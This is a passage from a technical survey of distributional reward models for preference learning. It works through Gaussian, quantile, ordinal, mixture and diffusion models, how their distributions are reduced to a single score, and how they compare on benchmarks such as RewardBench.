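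Larger variances increase the denominator and move the probability closer to 0.5. With a mean difference of 1, the probability is 0.73 without noise, 0.71 if both standard deviations are 0.5, 0.62 if both are 2, and 0.55 if both are 5.

The flattening does not depend on the approximation. With a margin of 1 and noise that adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability, the two possible margins, 4 and −2, give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55, compared with 0.73 without noise. In general, for a positive margin d and noise of ±e, the downward shift lowers the probability more than the upward shift raises it, because the logistic curve is steeper near zero and d − e is closer to zero than d + e. The average still stays above 0.5, because σ(d + e) is further above 0.5 than σ(d − e) can be below it. Gaussian noise consists of many such symmetric pairs of shifts, so it pulls every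 probability towards 0.5 but never changes which response is ahead.

The two formulas can give very different preference probabilities for the same outputs. With means of 2.0 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.5, Thurstone's formula gives 0.92 and the noisy Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.71. As the standard deviations shrink to zero, the first probability rises to 1 but the second rises only to 0.73, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats the choice as random even when the rewards are known exactly. Calculating preference probabilities from a model's means and variances therefore requires the formula the model was trained with.

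MacKay's formula also shows how such a model learns its variances. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean difference is −(1 − P)/S, where P is the probability of the observed choice and S is the square root in the denominator. A large variance therefore weakens the correction to the means. In the example, the correction falls from 0.27 without noise to 0.19 with standard deviations of 2. The derivative with respect to the total variance has the same sign as the mean difference, so training shrinks the variance when the chosen response has the higher mean and raises it when that response has the lower mean.

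The variance thus grows where labels contradict the means, which is how a model would learn aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* classifies the uncertainty of mean-and-variance models as aleatoric, whereas Zhou and colleagues call their variances epistemic. The loss doesn't directly support the epistemic reading, because a topic that never appears in training contributes nothing to the loss, and the variance there is whatever the network extrapolates. Zhou and colleagues found predicted standard deviations about 25% higher on *RewardBench* than on data like their training set, but the two datasets also differ in ways other than familiarity.

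### Learning the spread from ratings

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) is a Gaussian model that learns from preference pairs. By contrast, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train theirs, called URM, on ratings. Their data come from HelpSteer2, where annotators gave each response a score from 0 to 4 on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each attribute the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the maximum-likelihood loss for a rating R is, up to a constant,

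log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

If similar responses receive ratings of 1 and 3 equally often, the loss is lowest at μ = 2 and s = 1, which describes the ratings correctly. The spread reflects both disagreement between annotators and differences in quality that the model does not detect.

Lou and colleagues also tried a loss that draws a random reward from the distribution and takes its squared distance from the rating. The expected value of this loss is (μ − R)² + s², so any spread increases the loss. In their training runs, the spread shrank to about 0.01, but this version was slightly more accurate on *RewardBench*. The published benchmark score comes from this version, while the experiments on uncertainty use a different model, the maximum-likelihood version.

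URM combines the attribute scores into one reward with a weighted sum, but it measures uncertainty by adding the attribute variances without the weights. Suppose helpfulness has weight 0.9 and variance 0.2, and verbosity has weight 0.1 and variance 1.0. The reported uncertainty is 1.2, most of it from verbosity. If the attributes are independent, the variance of the reward itself is 0.9² × 0.2 + 0.1² × 1.0, or about 0.17, and nearly all of it comes from helpfulness.

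A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits some sets of ratings poorly. If 40% of people rate a response 1 and 60% rate it 4, the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 2.8, a score that nobody gave. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) avoids choosing a shape for the distribution by predicting quantiles. The τ-quantile is the value below which a share τ of the ratings falls. For a prediction q and a rating R, the loss is τ(R − q) if the rating is at or above the prediction and (1 − τ)(q − R) if it is below.

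For the 0.25-quantile in this example, predicting 1 gives an average loss of 0.6 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.45, and predicting 4 gives 0.4 × 0.75 × 3 = 0.90, so the model learns to output 1. For the 0.75-quantile, the better prediction is 4, so the two outputs together show the split between 1 and 4. Each quantile has its own linear layer, so nothing prevents the predicted 0.3-quantile from exceeding the 0.4-quantile, a fault called quantile crossing.

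Dorka trains these layers on ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A second network takes only the prompt as input and assigns each attribute a weight. The final τ-quantile is the weighted average of the attributes' τ-quantiles. This averaging does not generally produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka describes the result as one. If every rating for helpfulness is 4 and every rating for harmlessness is 0, an equal mixture has half its probability at 0 and half at 4, whereas averaging the quantiles with equal weights puts all the probability at 2. The final distribution therefore shows disagreement about an attribute but not conflict between attributes. The weights come from Bradley-Terry training on the mean of the final distribution, so preference pairs do not directly train its spread.

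### A probability for each rating

*Ordinal* models assign a probability to each step on a rating scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that needs no new output layer. The prompt asks a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9. The developers read off the model's probabilities for the nine digits as the next word and rescale them to sum to 1. The probability that the chosen response wins is

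Σ p(chosen gets s) × p(rejected gets less than s), summed over s = 1 to 9,

and the loss is its negative logarithm. If the chosen response gets 7 or 8 with equal probability and the rejected one 6 or 7, the chosen response wins with probability 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the probability of a tie, which the loss counts as a failure.

Training on pairs of nearly identical answers widens the predicted distributions, even when everyone agrees on how good the answers are. The model must give such answers nearly identical distributions. If it puts all the probability on a single rating, the answers always tie and the loss is enormous. If it spreads the probability evenly over the nine ratings, each answer wins with probability 4/9 and the loss is much smaller.

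The loss also depends only on which rating is higher. A model that uses just the ratings 4, 5 and 6 has the same loss as one that uses 1, 5 and 9 with the same probabilities, so a "7" has no fixed meaning. Labeling some responses as good, normal or bad fixes the scale by assigning these labels to the ratings 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. A simple version of the loss rewards the model only for putting probability in the right range. When a good answer is paired with a bad one, rating the good answer 7 or 9 gives the same loss, so the model has no incentive to separate the two answers further. The final version, Region Flooding Tuning, restores this incentive by widening the range of rating combinations that count.

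### Mixtures and samples

Zhou and colleagues combine several Gaussians in order to represent groups of people with different priorities. Eight small output heads, called experts, each give a mean and a standard deviation. In the first stage of training, the model maximises the probability of the labels under an equal-weight mixture of the experts. An expert that already explains a pair well gets most of the correction from it, so the experts specialise. In the second stage the experts stay fixed and a router learns to weight them according to the prompt. The probability that A wins is then

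Σ w(k) w(l) Φ( (μₖ(A) − μₗ(B)) / √(sₖ(A)² + sₗ(B)²) ), summed over all pairs of experts k and l,

where w(k) is the router's weight for expert k. (Zhou and colleagues also add a tiny constant under the square root to keep the calculation stable.)

Suppose one expert rewards humour and scores a risky joke 3 and a safe one 0. A second expert rewards safety and scores the risky joke 0 and the safe one 3. All standard deviations are small. With equal weights, the risky joke wins with probability 0.5. If the user asks for dark humour and the router gives the humour expert a weight of 0.9, the probability rises to 0.9. The spread between experts represents different tastes, while each expert's standard deviation represents noise in its scores.

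Wang and colleagues assume no formula for the distribution. Their model is a diffusion model, a kind of network better known for generating images. In training, they mix a real rating with a random amount of Gaussian noise, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the backbone's representation of the text, using squared error as the loss. To score a response, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a reward remains. Different starting noise leads to different rewards, and 32 of these rewards form the distribution.

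Preference pairs contain no ratings to add noise to, so Wang and colleagues give every chosen response a target of +0.5 and every rejected one −0.5, and add a Bradley-Terry loss on the denoised rewards. These targets make the spread harder to interpret. A mediocre answer that always beats bad answers and always loses to good ones gets +0.5 in some pairs and −0.5 in others, so the denoising loss favours a distribution with two peaks even though nobody disagrees about any of the pairs. The version trained on ratings doesn't have this problem.

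The sampling procedure also affects the spread. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, and the procedure multiplies the difference by seven. This guidance generally makes samples follow the text more closely but vary less, so their spread may not match what the network learned.

### What pairwise labels cannot determine

On a rating scale, a standard deviation of 1 means one point. A Gaussian model trained only on preference pairs has no such unit, because its predictions depend on the means and variances only through the ratio z, and many combinations of them give the same ratio.

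Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, which requires z = 0.25. A mean difference of 0.1 with standard deviations of 0.28 fits this result, and so does a mean difference of 1.0 with standard deviations of 2.8. In the first case the answers are almost equal in quality and people hold similar views about them, while in the second the answers are quite different and people disagree sharply about them. No number of further votes on this pair can distinguish the two cases, because both predict the same 60% preference.

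Comparing a response with several others helps narrow down its mean and standard deviation, because they must fit several ratios at once. But Fang and colleagues proved that these comparisons don't determine the common scale of the means and standard deviations. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, this scale could differ from prompt to prompt. A standard deviation of 2.0 on one prompt and 0.2 on another is therefore not evidence that people disagree more about the first.

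The noisy Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow such free rescaling, because the coin toss has a fixed amount of noise. For a single pair, though, a larger spread can still offset a larger mean difference. The probability is 60% for a mean difference of 0.41 with no spread, and also for a mean difference of 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 2.5 for each reward.

### The two-anchor remedy

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with extra labels on single responses. They choose two quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ below τ₂, and label whether each response reaches each threshold. Under the Gaussian model, the probability of reaching threshold τ is Φ((μ − τ)/s). Let q₁ and q₂ be these probabilities for the two thresholds, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Two equations with two unknowns give

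s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a response reaches the lower threshold and 16% think it reaches the upper one, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −1, so s is about 1 and μ is 0. If the shares are 69% and 31%, μ is still 0 but s is about 2. One threshold would not be enough to determine both μ and s, because a share of 84% at −1 fits a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 as well as a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.

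The training loss is the soft-label preference loss plus an anchor loss weighted by λ. Each response falls into one of three classes (below both thresholds, between them, or above both) with probabilities 1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂ and q₂. The anchor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class given by the anchor labels. In a simulation, the model with two anchors recovered both the true means and the true variances, while models trained on preferences alone did not.

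The proof assumes that an anchor label reflects a random person's opinion, so that repeated labels for a divisive response would differ. Existing preference datasets rarely contain anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generate them from the scores of another reward model or of language-model judges. They centre these scores and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile. Each response then has one fixed label, however much people disagree about it. If a divisive response gets a middling score, its label always places it between the thresholds, which lowers the estimated spread, and only the split votes in the preference data raise it.

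Such anchors provide a common scale, and the model outperformed its baselines on four datasets with split votes. But the anchors do not guarantee that the learned variance equals the variance of human opinion. Several human quality ratings per response would come much closer to what the proof assumes.

### Spread across several models

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, or how much the model would change with different training data, developers usually train or approximate several models and compare their scores. None of the losses described so far measures this directly. *RewardUQ* implements four such methods. Each produces a reward r and an uncertainty u, which are combined into the interval r ± βu, where β is chosen to set the interval's width.

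An *ensemble of heads* has one frozen backbone and K small networks (heads) on top, each with different random starting values. Each head trains on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The reward is the average of the K scores, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation. A penalty keeps each head's parameters near their starting values, so that the heads remain different where the data do not force them to agree. The heads cannot distinguish responses that the shared backbone represents in the same way. For example, if it represents a correct and an incorrect program identically, each head gives both programs the same score.

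An *ensemble of adapters* addresses this by changing the backbone too. Each member has its own output head and its own adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the layers of a language model. An adapter needs much less compute to train and much less storage than a full copy of the model.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets several predictions from one trained model by randomly switching off part of its internal signals. *RewardUQ* applies it to a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy still implies a reward,

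r(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + λ log Z(x),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained policy and the original model assign to response y for prompt x, and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two responses. Each random dropout pattern gives a slightly different reward, and the standard deviation over K patterns serves as the uncertainty.

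A *Bayesian linear head* needs neither copies nor random patterns. The reward is θ·z, where z is the backbone's representation of the prompt and response as a list of numbers, and θ is a list of weights. Instead of a single best θ, the method estimates a normal distribution over plausible values. In the version *RewardUQ* uses, the uncertainty is

u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), with H = λI + Σ (z(chosen) − z(rejected)) (z(chosen) − z(rejected))ᵀ,

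where the sum runs over the training pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ here sets how strongly the method assumes small weights in advance.

Suppose z has two features, one for formatting and one for the use of Fortran. In each of the 99 training pairs, the responses differ by 1 in formatting and do not differ in Fortran use. If λ is 1, the diagonal entries of H are 100 and 1. A response with only the formatting feature has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with only the Fortran feature has an uncertainty of 1. Adding labelled pairs that differ in Fortran use would reduce the Fortran uncertainty, as should happen with epistemic uncertainty. This version of H does not use the labels, so an even split among annotators does not affect the uncertainty.

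### Why ensembles need centred rewards

In the earlier example, one ensemble member scores a pair of responses 2.0 and 1.0, and the other scores them 7.0 and 6.0. The members agree about the preference and differ only in their arbitrary constants. With β = 1, however, the intervals around the responses' average scores imply a probability anywhere between 0.002 and 0.9997 that the first response is preferred.

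The centring penalty in *RewardUQ* is proportional to (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² for each member and training pair. Here the sums are 3 and 13, so the penalties are proportional to 9 and 169. Both fall to zero if each member's scores shift to 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. This shift removes the false disagreement and leaves the margins, and therefore the Bradley-Terry loss, unchanged.

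One can also remove the constants after training by subtracting each member's average score for a prompt's responses from its score for each response. Alternatively, one can take the standard deviation of the margins instead of the individual rewards. In the example, both members have a margin of 1.0, so this standard deviation is zero even without centring. It is also the better measure for comparing two responses, because members that overrate both equally do not disagree about which is better.

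The Bayesian head has a version of the same problem. If z has a third feature that encodes the prompt's topic and equals 1 for both responses, that feature cancels in every training pair. Its entry in H therefore stays at 1, and it adds 1 to each response's squared uncertainty. Two responses that differ only in formatting then each have an uncertainty of about 1, while the uncertainty of their reward difference, √((z(A) − z(B))ᵀ H⁻¹ (z(A) − z(B))), is only 0.1.

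Arbitrary constants can also affect mixtures, because the formula of Zhou and colleagues compares one expert's score for A with another's score for B. Suppose two equally weighted experts both give A a score of 3 and B a score of 0, with small standard deviations, so that A wins almost certainly. Adding 10 to all of one expert's scores changes neither its own comparisons nor the loss in the first training stage. But in one of the four combinations of experts, B now scores 10 and A scores 3, so the predicted probability that A wins drops to 0.75.

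### Outputs and costs compared

A point-estimate model runs the backbone once per response and then a very small output layer. In the table, K is the number of ensemble members, experts or dropout patterns, and "negligible" means small relative to one run of the backbone. The third column gives the kind of uncertainty the training loss supports, which sometimes differs from the kind the developers name.

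| Family | Output per response | Kind of uncertainty | Extra cost at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean and variance, sometimes per attribute | Aleatoric | Negligible |
| Quantile regression | A fixed set of quantiles | Aleatoric | Negligible |
| Ordinal | Probabilities for the ratings 1 to 9 | Aleatoric, plus an effect of avoiding ties | Negligible |
| Mixture of Gaussians | K means and variances, with weights | Aleatoric, with differences in taste shown separately | Negligible |
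| Diffusion | 32 sampled rewards | Aleatoric | 640 runs of a small network (32 samples, 10 steps, 2 predictions per step) |
| Ensemble of heads | K rewards | Epistemic, except for errors in the shared backbone | K small networks |
| Ensemble of adapters | K rewards | Epistemic | K runs of the backbone instead of one |
| Monte Carlo dropout with DPO | K rewards | Epistemic (approximate) | A run of the original model, and K runs of the final layer |
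| Bayesian linear head | Mean and standard deviation | Epistemic, for the last layer only | One matrix multiplication |

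## Reducing a reward distribution to one score

Most benchmarks accept only one score per response, so the developers of a distributional model must first choose a scalar reduction, a rule that turns each distribution into one number, such as its mean, median or lowest quantile. This choice can change which response scores higher. Point-estimate models don't require it because they already output a single score.

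### Six reductions and one pair of responses

Suppose response A scores 6 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while response B always scores 5.

| Reduction | A | B | Response ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8 | 5 | B |
| Median | 6 | 5 | A |
| Low quantile (here the 0.1-quantile) | 0 | 5 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2.4 | 5 | B |
| One random sample | 6 or 0 | 5 | A, 80% of the time |
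| Probability of beating the other response | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |

The low quantile and the mean minus k standard deviations are both cautious rules, and they are equivalent for normal distributions, where k = 1 gives the 0.16-quantile and k = 2.33 gives the 0.01-quantile. Dorka proposes another cautious rule, the expected value of −exp(−λr), in which a larger λ gives low rewards more weight. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this rule ranks responses by μ − λs²/2.

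Scoring each response with one random sample from its reward distribution adds noise to every comparison. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 75% of people prefer one of two responses, and the label is one person's vote. Always picking the favourite matches the label 75% of the time. Comparing one sample from each response picks the favourite 75% of the time, so it matches the label in 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of cases. Averaging many samples removes most of this noise and approaches the mean. If two reward distributions have means 1 apart and standard deviations of 2, one sample per response ranks the response with the higher mean first 64% of the time, and an average of 32 samples does so 98% of the time. The main diffusion model of Wang and colleagues scored 56.5 on *RewardBench 2* with one sample and 65.6 with 32.

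The probability of beating the other response depends on both responses and may not produce a ranking, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Suppose X scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise, Y always scores 3, and Z scores 5 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise. Then X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats X 64% of the time. One can still score each response by its average win probability against the others, but that score depends on which other responses are included.

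### Why the variances drop out for Gaussian models

When two responses have independent normal rewards, the one with the higher mean always has the higher win probability. The difference between the rewards, D = r(A) − r(B), is normal with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)². This gives the formula used earlier, P(A beats B) = Φ(z), where z = (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²).

The function Φ is strictly increasing and Φ(0) = 1/2, so the probability exceeds one half exactly when z is positive. The denominator of z is always positive, so z is positive exactly when μ(A) > μ(B). The standard deviations affect how far the probability is from one half, but not whether it is above or below.

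This is why the earlier predictions of 0.92 and 0.64, which came from the same means but different standard deviations, count the same in pairwise accuracy. Replacing every standard deviation with a random positive number would not change the accuracy. If a Gaussian model beats a point-estimate model on such a test, its means are better. Learning the variances may have improved the means during training, but the test does not measure whether the variances are right.

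The proof uses independence only to compute the variance. If the two rewards are jointly normal but correlated, the denominator changes but the sign of the numerator does not. More generally, A wins more than half the time when the median of D is above zero, and has the higher mean when the mean of D is above zero. The two rules can conflict only if the mean and median of D lie on opposite sides of zero, which requires an asymmetric distribution.

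### Skew: the average against the majority

The pair in the table has this asymmetry. The difference D is 1 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2, so its median is 1 and its mean is −0.2. A wins four comparisons in five, but its losses are large enough to give B the higher average.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a realistic case in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the answer's value by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average effect is +1.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of the votes.

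They also prove that ordinary preference training ranks responses by their average value to people if, roughly, the variation around the average is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Without that condition, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the averages, even from unlimited data. So if a model is trained on votes, the mean of the reward distribution it learns may not rank responses by their average value to people.

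A win probability calculated from two separate distributions can misstate how often annotators prefer one option to the other. Suppose again that two thirds of annotators value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other third value A at 0 and B at 5. A wins 67% of the votes, but independent draws from the two distributions give A a win probability of only 56%, with ties split evenly, because they sometimes pair one annotator's value for A with another's value for B.

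### Caution: a lower mean with less spread

Suppose reward distributions A and B are both normal, A with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and B with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A ranks higher by mean, but subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives −1 for A and −0.5 for B, which puts B ahead. B ranks higher whenever the multiple of the standard deviation subtracted is above 2/3. With a multiple of 0.4, which Wang and colleagues use for their diffusion model, A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.2, so A stays ahead.

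If these distributions are right, A still beats B 69% of the time, so the cautious rule lowers expected accuracy on a benchmark of votes. It can still be better for a system in which the harm from a very bad answer outweighs the benefit of a very good one. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01-quantile to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training. Half of their training labels rewarded helpfulness and the other half harmlessness, so a helpful but harmful answer tended to get a wide distribution with a low 0.01-quantile.

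A cautious rule penalises different answers depending on what the spread represents. If the spread is aleatoric, the rule penalises answers people disagree about, including harmless ones about matters of taste. If it is epistemic, the rule penalises answers unlike those in the training data, even though some may be excellent.

Dorka's exponential rule also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. With λ = 1, A scores 1 − 2 = −1 and B scores −0.125, so B ranks higher. Halving every mean and standard deviation does not change the preferences a Gaussian model predicts, but A then scores 0 and B scores −0.03, so A ranks higher. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem, because halving the rewards halves both the mean and the penalty.

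### Best-of-4: the lowest mean can be the likeliest winner

With more than two responses, the variances matter even for Gaussian models. Suppose three responses have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, and a fourth has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fourth has the lowest mean and loses to each of the others 54% of the time. Yet it is the best of the four about 43% of the time, compared with 19% for each of the others.

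The first three responses nearly always score between −0.1 and 0.3. The fourth beats all three when it scores above that range and loses to all three when it scores below it. Each of the other three comes first in only some of the cases where the fourth does not. The fourth also comes last about half the time.

If the label marks whichever response turned out best, choosing the fourth maximises expected accuracy, but choosing it for a user would lower the expected reward from 0.1 to 0. A rule that raises a reward model's score on a best-of-4 benchmark can therefore work poorly for best-of-N selection.

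### Matching the reduction to the label

Which reduction is right depends on how the benchmark's developers produced the label.

| Source of the label | Matching reduction | The mean gives the same order if |
|---|---|---|
| One vote or a majority vote on a pair | Probability of beating the other response | the reward difference is symmetric, for example normal |
| Comparison of average ratings | Mean | there are many raters |
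| Verified correctness | Probability of being correct | the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one |
| Choice of the best among several | Probability of being the best | all rewards are independent and normal with equal spread |

The number of raters matters for the second row. Suppose five people rate the first pair of responses, where 80% of people give A a 6, the rest give it a 0, and everyone gives B a 5. A's average exceeds 5 only if all five raters give it a 6, which happens 33% of the time. If the same five people vote on the pair instead, A wins the majority 94% of the time, so averaging and voting usually produce opposite labels. With three raters, A's average is higher 51% of the time, so the label is nearly random.

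The spread also matters for verified correctness. Suppose an answer counts as correct when its reward is above some threshold. In the caution example, with a threshold of −1, A is correct with probability 0.84 and B with probability 0.98. With a threshold of 1, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.02. The order therefore depends on the threshold, which preference pairs alone do not determine. A model trained on correctness labels doesn't have this problem, because its reward is either 0 or 1 and the mean is the probability p that the answer is correct. Ranking by p also works for items with exactly one correct response. If the judgments are independent, each response's chance of being the correct one is proportional to p/(1 − p), which rises with p.

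Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a mismatch between the prediction and the scoring function can make an informed forecaster lose to a constant forecast. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knows the true distribution and predicts its mean each day, while another always predicts 0.05. The informed forecaster wins easily under squared error, but under absolute error the constant forecast wins, with an error of 0.96 against 0.97. The best prediction under absolute error is the median, which in this skewed distribution is less than half the mean. When the informed forecaster predicts the median instead, the error falls to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that evaluators must either announce the scoring function in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

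### For and against the mean as the default

The mean is the usual choice, including for the diffusion and quantile models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also scores responses by the mean rating, although its training loss uses win probabilities.

The mean is a good choice of score partly because it needs no tuning constant and no information about the other responses. For a Gaussian pair, the response with the higher mean is also more likely to win. The mean of a weighted sum of attributes is the weighted sum of their means, which is not generally true of medians or other quantiles. The mean also suits reinforcement learning, where the policy maximises expected reward. In a basic policy-gradient method, replacing the mean with a fresh random draw from each response's distribution would give the same update on average, but with more noise.

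On a coarse rating scale, the mean also avoids ties. Suppose response A is rated 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, while B is rated 7 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. Both have a median and a most likely rating of 7, even though A's rating is higher than B's 64% of the time and never lower. Their means are 7.4 and 6.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi found many such cases when they compared eight reductions for language-model judges. For one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely ratings tied in 35% of *RewardBench* pairs, and the mean favoured the better response in 69% of those pairs.

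The main argument against the mean is that it relies on the distances between rewards, which preference data often leave undetermined. Squaring the scores in the first example keeps every individual comparison the same but changes the means to 28.8 for A and 25 for B, which reverses their order. Rankings by median, other quantiles or win probability would stay the same under any such stretching of the scale. This objection is serious for ordinal models trained only on pairs, because their ratings have no fixed meaning. The mean also gives a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences. That helps the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous elsewhere.

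Dorka adds that a test based on a single number doesn't show the main advantage of a distributional model. That is true of any reduction, so it's a reason to add other tests rather than replace the mean. The mean is a sensible default for the headline comparison with point-estimate models. If a model's distributions are skewed or have several peaks and the labels are votes, its developers should also report accuracy based on win probability.

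### Fixing the rule before the test

A distributional model produces many possible scores for the same test, so picking the best one after seeing the results gives it an unfair advantage over a point-estimate model, which produces only one.

Suppose two reductions are equally good, and on 100 of 500 items exactly one of them is right. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard deviation of √100 / 500, or 2 points, from chance alone. Reporting the better of the two raises the reported accuracy by 0.8 points on average, even though the model has not improved. With ten equally good reductions, the average gain is about 2.2 points if each pair differs on 100 items in this way. A quantile level or a multiple of the standard deviation can take any value in a range, so a researcher can easily try ten without noticing.

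For a model that draws samples, the sampling settings are also part of the reduction. Wang and colleagues tested several numbers of denoising steps on *RewardBench 2* and adopted the one that scored highest. Ten steps gave 65.6, while fifty gave 51.3. They also chose the network's size and the guidance strength on this benchmark, so the model's score there is probably somewhat too high. Their results on other benchmarks are a cleaner test because they kept the same settings.

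Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the rule on separate validation pairs, or by basing it on how the benchmark's labels were produced. For example, they can fairly use the mean when the labels are average ratings and the win probability when the labels are votes, as long as they decide this before seeing any test scores. They should also set the constants, the number of samples and the treatment of ties in advance.

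## Distributional and point-estimate models on accuracy benchmarks

In published comparisons, distributional reward models usually score between half a point and four points higher than the point-estimate models their developers chose as baselines. Most of these comparisons also change something besides the type of output, such as the training data or the number of models averaged. In the best-controlled experiment, a model that learned a realistic spread was slightly less accurate than its point-estimate counterpart.

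The table lists the main results. FsfairX is an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained from Llama 3 with the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM starts from FsfairX and predicts a rating for each of 19 attributes, which a small network weights according to the prompt. GRM is a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

| Model | Backbone | Training data | Scalar reduction | Baseline | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
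| QRM (2024) | FsfairX, frozen | Ratings on 19 attributes, then pairs | Mean | ArmoRM | RewardBench: 91.2 and 90.8 | +0.4 |
| URM, regression (2024) | FsfairX | HelpSteer2 ratings | None needed, as the spread is near zero | Same model without a spread | RewardBench: 89.9 and 88.3 | +1.6 |
| URM, maximum likelihood (2024) | FsfairX | HelpSteer2 ratings | Mean or one sample | Same model without a spread | RewardBench: 87.6 and 88.3 | −0.7 |
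| Ordinal model (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 130,000 pairs | Mean rating | Bradley-Terry loss | Four benchmarks | +1.1 to +2.1 |
| PRISM (2026) | GRM, frozen | Pairs and context labels | Prediction from the mixture | One Bradley-Terry head | RewardBench: 91.8 and 89.9 | +1.9 |
| Diffusion model (2026) | FsfairX, frozen | 569,000 samples rated on 19 attributes | Mean of 32 samples | ArmoRM | Average of six scores: 66.2 and 62.3 | +3.9 |

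PURM (2025), the Gaussian model that learns from preference pairs, does not appear in the main tables of the 2026 papers, so it is hard to compare with these models.

### URM with and without a distribution

Lou and colleagues trained three versions of URM on the same ratings, from the same starting weights. URM-Det has an ordinary output layer that gives one number per attribute. URM-MLE is the maximum-likelihood version described earlier, and URM-Reg minimises the squared error of a randomly drawn reward. They repeated the experiment with two backbones, both already reward models. The table gives the *RewardBench* scores.

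| | Skywork backbone (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) | FsfairX backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone before URM training | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| URM-Det | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| URM-Reg | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |
| URM-MLE | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |

URM-Reg scores 5.5 points higher than FsfairX. URM-Det gains 3.9 points without any distribution, just from further training on HelpSteer2, so the distribution can explain only part of URM-Reg's gain. When the starting point was the Skywork model, which had already learned from HelpSteer2, the same training lowered URM-Det's score by half a point.

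URM-Reg still beats URM-Det by 0.9 and 1.6 points, but its predicted spread can't explain the difference. URM-Reg's expected loss, (μ − R)² + s², is the ordinary squared error plus a term that does not contain the rating R, so training does not fit the spread to the labels.

Lou and colleagues suggest that the noise during training makes URM-Reg more robust. Another possible cause is that they averaged the weights of two training runs to produce URM-Reg. Averaging helped URM-Reg considerably and URM-Det only marginally, and it made URM-MLE worse. They do not say whether URM-Det's scores in the table also come from averaged weights.

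URM-MLE, the version that learns a spread from the ratings, scores 0.3 and 0.7 points below URM-Det. Scores vary between runs by 0.1 to 0.4 points, so these differences are only weak evidence that learning the spread lowers accuracy, but they show no benefit from it. If Lou and colleagues also sampled rewards at test time, as their description of the architecture suggests, sampling noise would explain part of the gap. They expect URM-MLE to do better on data whose quality varies more than HelpSteer2's.

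The model that scored 92.9 on the Skywork backbone also uses a small network to weight the attributes. Lou and colleagues trained this network on 80,000 pairs that turned out to overlap with *RewardBench*. Without it, the four category scores average 92.6, compared with 92.5 for the backbone before any URM training.

### Quantile and ordinal models

Dorka's Quantile Reward Model (QRM) beats ArmoRM by 0.4 points on *RewardBench*. The two models share a backbone and most of their training data, though Dorka used at most 60,000 examples per attribute. Given the benchmark's category sizes, each model's overall score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. QRM's largest category lead is 1.7 points on Chat Hard, or 8 of 456 pairs, and it trails ArmoRM by 1.1 points on Safety.

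QRM's architecture also gives it no advantage when one uses only the mean. Each of the 19 quantiles for an attribute is a linear function of the backbone's features z, and so is their average:

(1/19) Σ (wₖ·z + bₖ) = w̄·z + b̄.

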